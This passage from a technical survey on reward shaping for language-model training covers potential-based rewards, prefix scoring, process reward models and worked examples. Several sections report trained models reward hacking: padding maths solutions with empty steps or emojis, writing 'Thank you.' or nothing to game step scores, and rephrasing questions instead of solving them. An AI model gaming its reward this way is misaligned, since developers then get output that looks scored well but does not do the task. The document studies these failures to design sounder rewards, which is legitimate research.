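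Suppose V_E is 10, Q_E is 8, V_I is 4 in both states, γ is 1 and the bonus is 5. The action's combined value is 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, compared with 14 for the state, although the action is worse under the base reward. ADOPS reduces the bonus from 5 to just under 2. It would not have changed a bonus of 1, because the action's combined value would have been 13, which is already below 14.

This allows the total bonus to depend on the learner's actions, which no potential-based method permits. The condition resembles the one Skalse and colleagues derived for a single known task, but it uses critics instead of knowledge of which actions are optimal. The guarantee therefore depends on the critics being accurate. It also requires that training never settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would look no worse when evaluated under the old policy and strictly better under the new one.

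Critics are least accurate early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version called ADOPES, which phases in the corrections gradually. The table compares each method with the plain RND bonus.

| Method | Treatment of the bonus | Result in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment at the end | Takes back everything on the last step | Never scored (one run per version) |
| GRM, delay of one step | Takes back each bonus on the next step | Worse than RND |
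| PIES, adapted to the bonus | Fades out by the middle of training | Good at first, then fell sharply and did not recover |
| ADOPS | Corrects reversed preferences | Higher average score than RND |
| ADOPES | Phases in the same corrections | Highest score, significantly better than RND (p = 0.038) |

The decline under PIES suggests that the learner still needed the exploration bonus when its influence ended.

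### Potentials computed from the policy

A potential can also come from the learner, such as a language model's confidence that it will answer correctly. The 1999 proof uses the same fixed Φ for all policies. If each policy πᵢ has its own potential Φᵢ, its shaped return from the start state is its base return minus Φᵢ(s₀), and these offsets can reverse the ranking of policies.

Suppose model A answers a question correctly 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The potential is the model's own confidence, which at the prompt is 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, A's shaped return is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and B's is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A developer who used the shaped return to choose between them would pick the worse model. An algorithm that differentiated through the potential as well as the policy could raise the shaped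 return by lowering the model's confidence at the prompt.

The developer can avoid both problems by freezing a copy of the model and using it to score both answers. If the copy's potential at the prompt is 0.7, the shaped returns are −0.1 and −0.2, in the right order. A policy-gradient algorithm can do the same for each batch of answers and treat the potentials as constants. Within the batch, the potential is a fixed function of the text so far, so it does not bias the average update. The developer can refresh the copy between batches.

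Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance during training. It separates cases of potential-based shaping by what the potential depends on.

| The potential depends on | What the theory supports |
|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | Invariance, with time as part of the state |
| A summary that evolves as a Markov process, such as a belief about the environment | Invariance, with the summary as part of the state |
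| The current policy, the critic or stored data | At most a result about a larger process that includes the learner, which does not imply invariance in the original task |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | A result about histories only |
| Information from after the transition, used to re-score only the arrival | No invariance, because the terms no longer cancel |

When the potential depends on the policy being trained, freezing it between updates turns training into a series of ordinary shaping problems. These all have the same optimal policies, but the theorem does not show that a learner moving from one to the next will converge. If retraining raises a state's potential from 3 to 8, the correct shaped value of that state falls by 5, so the estimate of a critic that had learned the old value is now 5 too high. Bahrpeyma identifies how the speed of such changes relates to the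 stability of learning as an open problem.

The survey covers a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) that gives a guarantee for potentials that depend on the history of training. If the potential is bounded and only increases as training proceeds, the learned policy eventually comes as close to optimal as desired. A potential that can rise by at most 10 in total can rise by 0.1 or more at most 100 times, so the advantage it can give to a bad policy eventually becomes negligible. The guarantee does not cover a potential that keeps moving up and down with the policy.

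According to the survey, the invariance results also apply only to rewards that a designer adds to a base reward. If developers retrain a reward model during training and use its score as the only reward, there is no separate base reward whose optimal policies the retraining could preserve.

Shaping with a frozen copy still requires a safe terminal potential. If the total reward includes the copy's confidence in the finished answer, training favours answers the copy is confident about, and each refresh of the copy can carry the model's increased confidence into the next potential.

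## Scoring unfinished text

To use potential-based shaping on text, a developer needs a number for every prefix, including prefixes that end mid-sentence. A good potential approximates the value of the state, which for text with a single outcome reward is the score the finished text is likely to get. Scoring the prefix as if it were already finished can give a very different number. For example, "The capital of Australia is" is useless as an answer, but the model that wrote it may need only one more word to get full marks.

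### The change in BLEU after each word

Machine translation was an early test case. Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which combines the shares of an output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that giving the model this score only at the end is equivalent to giving every token the same reward. The score therefore does not indicate which words were good.

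In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) rewarded each token with the change in BLEU it caused. The potential of an unfinished translation is its BLEU score so far. A finished translation has a potential of zero but receives its full BLEU score as a reward, so the rewards add up to the final score. Ordinary BLEU is zero until the output contains a four-word sequence that matches the reference, so the first three words would receive no reward. To avoid this, Bahdanau and colleagues started every count at 1 instead of 0.

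Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) object in *BERT as a Teacher* that a score normalized by the length so far gives poor differences between successive scores. Suppose the score is the share of words so far that match the reference. A perfect ten-word translation scores 1 after every word, so the first word earns 1 and the other nine earn 0, although all ten are correct. The penalty for a mistake also depends on its position. A wrong second word lowers the share from 1 to 0.5, while a wrong tenth word lowers it only to 0.9.

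The standard BLEU formula also penalizes outputs shorter than the reference, but Schmidt and Hofmann leave this penalty out of their analysis. With it, a perfect ten-word translation scores about 0.10 after three words, 0.37 after five and 1 after ten. Each correct word then raises the score, but the first few raise it very little.

None of this changes which translation is best, but experimental results differ on how much the intermediate rewards help learning. Bahdanau and colleagues trained on 153,000 German–English sentence pairs. Their best validation score in the first ten training passes was 23.16 with shaping and 22.61 without it. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared rewards with and without shaping on three much larger tasks, averaging at least five runs for each setting.

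| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Final BLEU only | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Change in BLEU after each token | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| The same, with a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |

Shaping changed the score by at most 0.02 points. The choice of algorithm probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that multiplies each token's update by the full return from that token on, so shaping acted only as a baseline. The learned baseline had no clear effect either. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model already concentrated its probability on similar translations, which left little noise to remove. Bahdanau and colleagues instead used a critic that learned from one-step predictions, and such a critic can use intermediate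 rewards before it has learned to predict the final score.

### Reward models trained on complete texts

For chat models, developers usually score answers with a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare two complete answers to the same prompt, and training minimizes

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The same network will also output a number for a prefix, so it seems to provide a potential for free.

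*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the score a reward model gives an unfinished text may be arbitrary when the model is trained only on preferences between complete texts. The loss contains only the scores of complete texts, so two reward models that agree on all of these have the same loss even if they disagree on every prefix. No amount of this preference data can distinguish between them. In the proof, the score of a text is the sum of the rewards for its tokens. The data determine the sum for a complete text, but many sets of token rewards have the same sum. In the extreme case, every token except the last has a reward of zero, so every prefix scores zero, however promising it is.

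The theorem concerns what the data determine, and a real network may do better than the worst case. If it has learned to recognise a helpful answer, it may well recognise an unfinished one. Rashid and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. At each step, the program takes the ten most likely next tokens. It adds each token's log probability to a multiple of the reward model's score for the prefix ending in that token, then uses these sums to choose a token.

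An earlier method, ARGS, used a reward model trained only on complete texts. Rashid and colleagues also trained theirs on prefixes, and counted a prefix as preferred if it came from the preferred text. With enough data, the gap between two prefix scores reflects how often texts that begin with the first prefix beat texts that begin with the second. The scores in the table come from a separate reward model for complete texts and are averaged over 100 outputs. In both guided rows, the program always chose the token with the highest sum.

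| Guidance | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Reward model trained on complete texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model also trained on prefixes | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |

Guidance by the scores from complete-text training beat no guidance on all three tasks, so the scores were not arbitrary in practice. Training on prefixes improved the summaries further but made no difference to the dialogues. The gain on general instructions was only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 0.12.

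A small test with people gave a more pessimistic result. Two people judged which of two summaries looked more promising, and Rashid and colleagues compared their choices with the scores of a reward model trained on complete texts. The choices matched the scores 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time when the summaries stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Guessing would give 50%. There were only ten pairs at each length, and people may themselves be poor judges of unfinished summaries.

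Bad prefix scores do more harm in guided decoding than in shaping, because decoding acts on them immediately and nothing corrects the choice later. In shaping with a safe terminal potential, they can slow learning but do not change the optimum, as Devlin and Kudenko's experiments with random potentials illustrate. Li and colleagues' RED method, which rewards each token with the change in an ordinary reward model's score, improved three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gain was larger with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that has a critic, than with RLOO, which has none. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's dependence on the quality of its samples, but it could also be because shaping mainly helps the critic.

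### A good opening with a bad ending

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the model can write one of two four-part answers. The charming answer opens with warm, confident advice but ends by recommending hot water, which sets the stain. The plain answer starts dully but ends with good advice. A reward model gives the prompt alone a score of 0 and scores the answers as follows.

| Text so far | Charming answer | Plain answer |
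|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First two parts | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| First three parts | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Complete answer | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A developer could turn these scores into rewards in three ways. With γ = 1, the total rewards are:

| Reward for each part | Charming answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| The raw score of the text so far | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| The change in score, plus the final score at the end | 0.6 | 1.6 |
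| The same, but with a terminal potential of zero | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With raw scores, the charming answer wins because its opening is counted three times before its ending is counted once. Raw scores also favour length, since any added part with a positive score raises the total, even if it makes the answer worse. If the charming answer had a fifth part that lowered its score from 0.3 to 0.2, its total would still rise to 2.9.

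Adding the final score to the changes in score doubles every total and preserves the ranking, but only because the same model scores both the prefixes and the finished answers. Suppose instead that a more reliable judge gave the charming answer a final score of 0.3 and the plain one 0.8, while the prefix scorer gave the complete answers 0.9 and 0.3. The totals would then be 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the charming answer would again rank first. With a terminal potential of zero, the totals are 0.3 and 0.8 regardless of how the prefix scorer scores the finished text.

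Even in this safe version, the opening can mislead a learner for a while. The four parts of the charming answer earn 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. An algorithm that looks one step ahead, with a critic that starts at zero, first credits the charming opening with 0.8 and the plain one with 0.2. It attributes the bad ending to the last part alone. The openings' values become 0.3 and 0.8 only after the critic has learned that the charming opening leads to a further −0.5 and the plain one to a further 0.6. An algorithm that uses the full return assigns 0.3 and 0.8 from the first update, but then the potential has no effect on the choice of opening. If training stops early, the one-step learner may still tend to choose charming openings.

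### Forecasting the finished score

The opening gets a misleading 0.8 because it is judged on its own. If every continuation ended in the same bad advice, a forecast of the final score would be 0.3. Researchers have tried several ways to make such a forecast or do without one.

| Method | What it provides for a prefix | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion | The mean final score if a given model finishes the text | Many sampled completions, or a trained value model |
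| Best completion | The highest final score that any continuation can reach | A value model trained with a maximum over next tokens |
| Pairwise ranking | No score, only an order among the next tokens sampled | Several sampled outputs per prompt |
| Attention-based redistribution | A share of the final score, known only afterwards | Almost none |

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the average directly by sampling several completions from the model at each position in a paraphrase and averaging the scores that a learned judge gave them. This takes a lot of computation. With eight completions at each of the 49 unfinished positions in a 50-token answer, the model has to generate about 9,800 extra tokens.

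They used the average after each token as that token's multiplier in the policy-gradient update. They called this reward shaping, although they did not take differences. The method is sound because the average estimates Q, the correct multiplier in theory. Using the same averages as rewards in an algorithm that adds up all later rewards would be a mistake, because it would count the same prospects repeatedly, as with the raw scores in the wine example.

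When the average score of sampled completions is used as the potential, its change from one prefix to the next is Q − V, the advantage of the token just written, so a one-step learner gets the right signal before its critic has learned anything. But the estimates are noisy. If half the completions pass a check, the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25. Most single tokens change the chance of success by far less than that.

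Controlled decoding, a 2024 method, reduces the computation by training a value model to predict the average score of a base model's completions. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to using the average. In their example, the base model continues one opening to a text that scores 6 or a text that scores −6, with equal probability, and always continues a second opening to a text that scores 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the value model scores the second opening higher, although only the first can lead to the best text. They argue that a value function meant to improve a model should not depend on that model's current behavior.

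They raise a similar objection to their own 2024 method, which trains on prefixes and gives each one the label of the complete text it comes from. Suppose the best answer shares its opening with two bad ones, and a mediocre answer with a different opening loses to the best answer but beats both bad ones. The shared opening has then won only one comparison out of three, so it scores lower than the mediocre answer's opening even though it can lead to the best answer.

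FaRMA, a 2025 method, aims to give each prefix the score of its best completion. A prefix's score should therefore equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Training alternates between fitting the usual preferences between complete texts and reducing the squared difference between each prefix's score and that maximum. The network outputs a score for every possible next token at once, so finding the maximum takes little computation.

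In guided decoding with a 1-billion-parameter language model, FaRMA called its reward model about 53 times per summary, while controlled decoding called its own about 603 times. FaRMA wrote 100 summaries in 5 minutes with an average score of 2.05, and controlled decoding took 29 minutes and averaged 1.15. PPO, which retrains the language model, also reached 2.05. The two guided methods differ in network design and training data as well as in what they estimate, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of aiming for the best completion.

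A maximum over a whole vocabulary is also vulnerable to overestimated scores for tokens that training rarely covered. Bahdanau and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, even though their critic averaged over next tokens. The critic sometimes gave very high values to unlikely words, so they added a penalty that pulled its predictions towards their mean. Without the penalty, the best validation score fell from 23.16 to 20.55.

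Whether the best or the average completion is the better forecast depends on how much the model can change. With the KL penalty that developers commonly use, the optimal value of a prefix is

(1/β) log E[exp(β × final score)],

where E is the average over the reference policy's completions and a larger β means a weaker penalty. As β approaches zero this becomes the average completion, and as β grows it approaches the best one. In the example, the risky opening is worth about 5.3 at β = 1 and about 1.7 at β = 0.1, while the safe one is worth 4 in both cases. A developer who lets the model move far from its reference policy should therefore prefer the risky opening, and one who keeps it close should prefer the safe one.

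### Ranking the next token

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2023), in *Learning to Rank Generation with Pairwise Partial Rewards*, consider it too ambitious to score every prefix accurately. Their method compares only prefixes that differ in the last token. The model writes several outputs for the same input, and the program arranges them in a tree that forks where outputs diverge. It values each branch by its best-scoring output. Training then raises the probability of the token on the better branch until it exceeds the alternative's by a set margin.

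The models were trained to paraphrase questions, using a score that rewards keeping the meaning while changing the words. A model that has learned the right preferences for early tokens should do well even when it picks the most likely token at each step. Otherwise, it should need a search that keeps several candidates open. The table gives the scores of a T5 language model under both procedures.

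| Training | Likeliest token each time | Search with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference paraphrases | 52.2 | 45.6 |
| Ranking complete outputs (BRIO) | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| Ranking next tokens | 95.3 | 95.6 |

Both ranking methods reached about the same score with a wide search, but only the model trained on token comparisons did almost as well without it. In a single-run comparison, ranking next tokens alone scored 82.5 with the wide search, and adding a term that trains the model to imitate the best sampled output raised the score to 95.5. The same metric supplied the training signal and the evaluation, so these scores measure how well the model learned the metric.

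The ranking is not a reward, so the 1999 theorem does not apply to it. It also does not measure how much better one branch is than another, and a single lucky sample can decide a comparison. In the example with final scores of 6, −6 and 4, the risky opening ranks first if even one sample reaches 6, no matter how many reach −6.

### Dividing up the final score

The attention-based method of Chan and colleagues divides the score among the tokens only after the answer is finished, so it requires no forecasting. It adds almost no computation because the reward model already computes the attention weights, but the reward model and the language model must divide text into the same tokens. Chan and colleagues compared the method with giving the whole score at the end and with spreading it evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

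| Task | Score at the end | Even spread | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain, even though it gives no information about which tokens mattered. It also remained stable on film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, where several runs with a single final reward collapsed. Token-level rewards may therefore help largely by making the critic's task easier. In dialogue, distributing the reward by attention weights greatly reduced the critic's prediction error, and a separate language model preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary training 69% of the time.

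Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, because attention weights are never negative. In the wine example, the advice to use hot water would earn a positive share of the 0.3. If the reward model gave that advice the most attention weight when lowering the score, the advice would earn the largest share. Rewarding the change in score instead gives the last part −0.4.

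Dividing a score in hindsight also causes a problem for algorithms that credit each token only with the rewards from that token on. These algorithms assume that a token cannot affect earlier rewards, but every later token changes the earlier shares. Suppose a model can end its answer at token 10 or continue to token 20, the final score is 1 either way, and the program spreads it evenly. If the model stops, the rewards from token 10 on add up to 1/10. If it continues, they add up to 11/20. Continuing looks more than five times as good, although the two complete answers have the same total. With a final score of −1, stopping would look better. With attention weights, the size of the distortion depends on where the weight falls. Crediting every token with the total for the whole answer would remove the distortion, but then the way the program divides the score would make no difference.

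## Rewarding the steps of a reasoning chain

An unfinished mathematical solution is easier to judge than an unfinished chat answer, because each line can be right or wrong on its own. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Developers train PRMs on step labels, which come from people who check each step or from a program that samples completions from that step and checks their final answers. Sampling needs no annotators, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 extra completions.

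*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping, which would mean they preserve the optimal policy. Whether they do depends on how the training program turns their scores into rewards.

### Sum, difference and minimum

Suppose a long solution has five steps, each scored 0.9, and reaches a wrong answer because of a mistake that the PRM did not detect. A short solution has two steps, scored 0.8 and 0.95, and reaches the right answer, which earns an outcome reward of 1. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the prompt, the totals are as follows.

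| Rule | Long wrong solution | Short correct solution, step rewards only | Short correct solution, with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 4.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Changes in score, terminal potential zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Summing the step scores ranks the wrong solution first even with the outcome reward, and a sixth step scored 0.9 would raise that solution's total to 5.4. A better PRM would not fix this, because if it had given the incorrect fifth step 0.1, the sum would still be 3.7.

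Under the difference rule, the steps of the long solution receive rewards of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and −0.9, so padding adds no reward and only the outcome reward separates the two solutions. Scoring each solution by its minimum step score also gives no credit for padding, but without the outcome reward this method ranks the wrong solution first, because it depends on the PRM scoring the worst step correctly.

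Summing step rewards can also favour short solutions, even when the steps they leave out were needed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, which is never positive. With this reward, the sum is −0.53 for the long solution and −0.27 for the short one, and each further step with a probability of 0.9 lowers the sum by about 0.11.

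### Reward for empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how badly summing step rewards can fail. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the PRM score of each step. In the PRM's training data, a step counted as correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer. A useless line after a sound beginning therefore counts as correct, because the solution can still reach the right answer.

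The model learned to write more and more short steps, some of which were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, such as "ready" and "nothing", scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but there were so many steps that the total return was 146. At 0.12 each, 42 empty steps add as much to the return as a correct answer.

Simple corrections for length did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and added nonsense steps, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, all three padded versions could still receive more reward than the original. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps also failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, since repeating a step with an above-average score raises the average.

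They proposed two remedies. Clip replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Most steps then earn 0, weak steps earn a penalty, and no step can earn a positive reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns only the outcome reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. From any step before the last, the rewards add up to

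(score of this step) + (reward for correctness),

so the number of later steps no longer matters.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, so it does not always preserve the ranking of steps by their chance of leading to a correct answer. In the 1999 form, the return from a step onwards is the outcome reward minus the potential of the text before the step, so the step's own score cancels. Delta subtracts a step's score from the reward of the previous step, before the model has written the step, so the update for the step includes its score but not the subtraction. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5, and the model can continue with a line that scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, or with one that scores 0.3 and succeeds 60% of the time. The expected returns are 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and 0.3 + 3.0 = 3.3, so training favours the line that is less likely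 to succeed. The damage is limited because scores differ by at most 1, so training can only favour the worse line if its chance of success is less than 20 percentage points below the alternative's.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the model picks the likeliest token each time and when it samples.

| Reward | Likeliest token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
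| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness and raw step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Gao and colleagues report the raw scores after one epoch because accuracy fell further after that. They then tried Clip and Delta together on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points with sampling and changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose the most likely token. Clip and Delta prevented the severe loss of accuracy, but the PRM added little to the correctness reward.

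### Credit for the worst step

Developers also use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, and they usually rank each one by its lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin the whole solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should use the same rule. Its method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's score, and gives later steps a return of 0.

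To implement this, they multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where the sum is over all steps, and then add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With their setting of T = 0.1, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give a total of 0.101.

An example from their training runs shows a second problem with summation, besides padding. One response began with three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. Summation gave the planning steps multipliers of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six solution steps negative ones. Training on such examples teaches a model to plan without solving the problem. The minimum rule gave all nine steps multipliers between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty at the first wrong step.

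Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on human labels for individual steps and used it with about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, even when they added rewards for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks under the minimum rule, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
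|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Correctness only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Lowest step score only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Lowest step score, with correctness on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on answer checks, and on MATH it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the updates. Combining the two worked best, but most of the lead in the headline result of 53.3% comes from one contest, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination improved that model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with about 3.4 points for each of the other two models.

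The minimum rule delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the PRM reward eventually rose while correctness fell, in one case after 270 updates. The models wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless line gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. These outputs contain no bad step, so their minimum score is high. If the step rewards had been differences between successive potentials, with a terminal potential of zero, these outputs would have earned only their outcome reward of 0.

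Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiments. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reran PURE with other PRMs and had to score some runs at the last checkpoint before the model started exploiting the reward.

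The minimum rule, like the reasoning bonus of Zhang and colleagues, is not policy-invariant when used with the outcome reward, because correct solutions with different lowest scores earn different total rewards.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for raising a second policy's chance of success. They call this policy the prover. If V(s) is the probability that the prover completes the partial solution s correctly, a step from s to s' earns

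V(s') − V(s).

This reward is a potential difference with γ = 1. At the end of a solution, the prover has nothing left to write, so V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The terminal potential is therefore the outcome reward R. If the step rewards have weight α and there are no other rewards or costs, the total is (1 + α)R − αV(prompt), so a fixed prover preserves the ranking of policies on each prompt, however good or bad the prover is. A trained verifier only estimates V, so the developer should replace its estimate for the finished solution with the actual outcome.

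However, the guarantee applies only if each step's update includes the rewards of all later steps. In that case, the shaping reward acts as a baseline, and the algorithm gives no special credit to the step that made progress. Setlur and colleagues instead multiply each step's update by

Q(s, a) + α[V(s') − V(s)],

where Q is the success rate of the model in training after the step. This includes the step's own progress under the prover but no later progress.

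Suppose the prover succeeds 50% of the time from the current state. After step A, the model in training always succeeds, but the prover does so only 10% of the time. After step B, both succeed 90% of the time. With α = 1, the multipliers are:

| Prover's progress counted | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| This step only | 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3 |
| This step and all later steps | 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3 |

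The first row favours step B even though the model does better after step A, so the guarantee does not apply to the method. However, the method gives immediate credit for progress, even in a solution that eventually fails. This helps most on hard problems, where the model rarely completes a solution and outcome rewards alone give little guidance.

The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the model in training, the measured progress is the model's own advantage, and the average update points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that distinguishes between the model's steps without ranking them very differently from the model, like the one in the example above.

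One way to get such a prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If two steps lead to single-attempt success rates of 10% and 20%, the rates with four attempts are 34% and 59%, so the gap grows from 10 to 25 points. With 32 attempts, the rates are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

A very strong prover also shows why the change in V is a better step reward than V itself. If the model merely restates the question, a strong prover can still solve the problem, so V stays high and its change is zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

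In experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, training with rewards for progress improved test accuracy by more than 7% over training with a learned outcome reward model, and reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The models it was helping to train soon became stronger than it was, but the gains continued.

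Later work is more explicitly cautious about using the potential form. *TACO* (2026) checks whether a probe answer is correct before and after a model uses a tool, and rewards the difference. It calls the 1999 theorem a "soundness argument" for this reward rather than a guarantee, because it applies the reward to whole groups of attempts and the probe only approximates the value. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that stays high while a proof is free of errors and collapses at the first error. It treats this potential as a model of good step credit, since the true value function is not available during training.

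### Step rewards from outcome labels

The implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues avoids step labels altogether. It defines the score of a complete answer y as

r(y) = β log(π₁(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₁ is a language model that serves as the reward model, π₀ is a fixed reference model and β is a positive constant. Training adjusts π₁ until r is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, which requires only outcome labels. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm divides r into one term per token. With β = 0.05, a token that is three times as likely under π₁ as under π₀ earns about 0.055.

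These token rewards are potential differences. The potential of a prefix is β log(π₁(prefix)/π₀(prefix)), which is 0 at the prompt and r(y) at the end. Yuan and colleagues prove that it also equals

β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over the reference model's completions of the prefix. To see why, note that exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π₁(y)/π₀(y). Weighting this ratio by π₀'s probability for each completion leaves π₁'s probabilities, and adding them up gives the ratio for the prefix. The potential is therefore the same forecast as the optimal value of a prefix under a KL penalty, with β in place of 1/β.

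In an implicit process reward model (PRM), the scores of all complete texts determine the score of every prefix, unlike in the ordinary reward models that Rashid and colleagues studied. But a training set covers only a tiny share of possible texts, and if r scores the rest incorrectly, the prefix scores will be wrong too.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) describes PRIME, a training method that adds this model's token rewards to the outcome reward. The terminal potential is r(y), which estimates the outcome but is not an exact multiple of it, so PRIME is not policy-invariant. To limit errors in this estimate, PRIME retrains the reward model after each batch on the latest answers and their true outcomes. A wrong answer with a high r(y) can receive too much reward until the next updates lower its score. During training, the reward model's accuracy at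 telling correct from wrong answers gradually fell when Cui and colleagues kept the model fixed, but rose when they updated it.

PRIME's baseline also departs from the potential form. It reduces every token's reward by the average token reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so the total reduction grows with length. If that average is 0.001, an answer with 1,000 extra tokens loses 1 point, as much as a correct answer earns. If the average is negative, extra tokens add reward. Cheng and colleagues found a similar bias when they subtracted an average for each step, and their model learned to write its entire solution as one very long step.

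After 240 updates, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, up from 28.8% before training. The same model trained on outcomes alone averaged 36.9%. PRIME needed 40% as many updates as outcome-only training to reach the same training reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that token rewards from an existing process reward model gave better results than PRIME. It argues that a reward model trained explicitly on the correctness of steps assigns credit more reliably than one that learns from outcomes during the run.

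### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these results compare methods after the same number of updates, without counting the compute used to produce the step rewards. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared them at equal compute. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut and used the share that succeeded to estimate V. They credited each segment with the change in V, in addition to the usual GRPO advantage.

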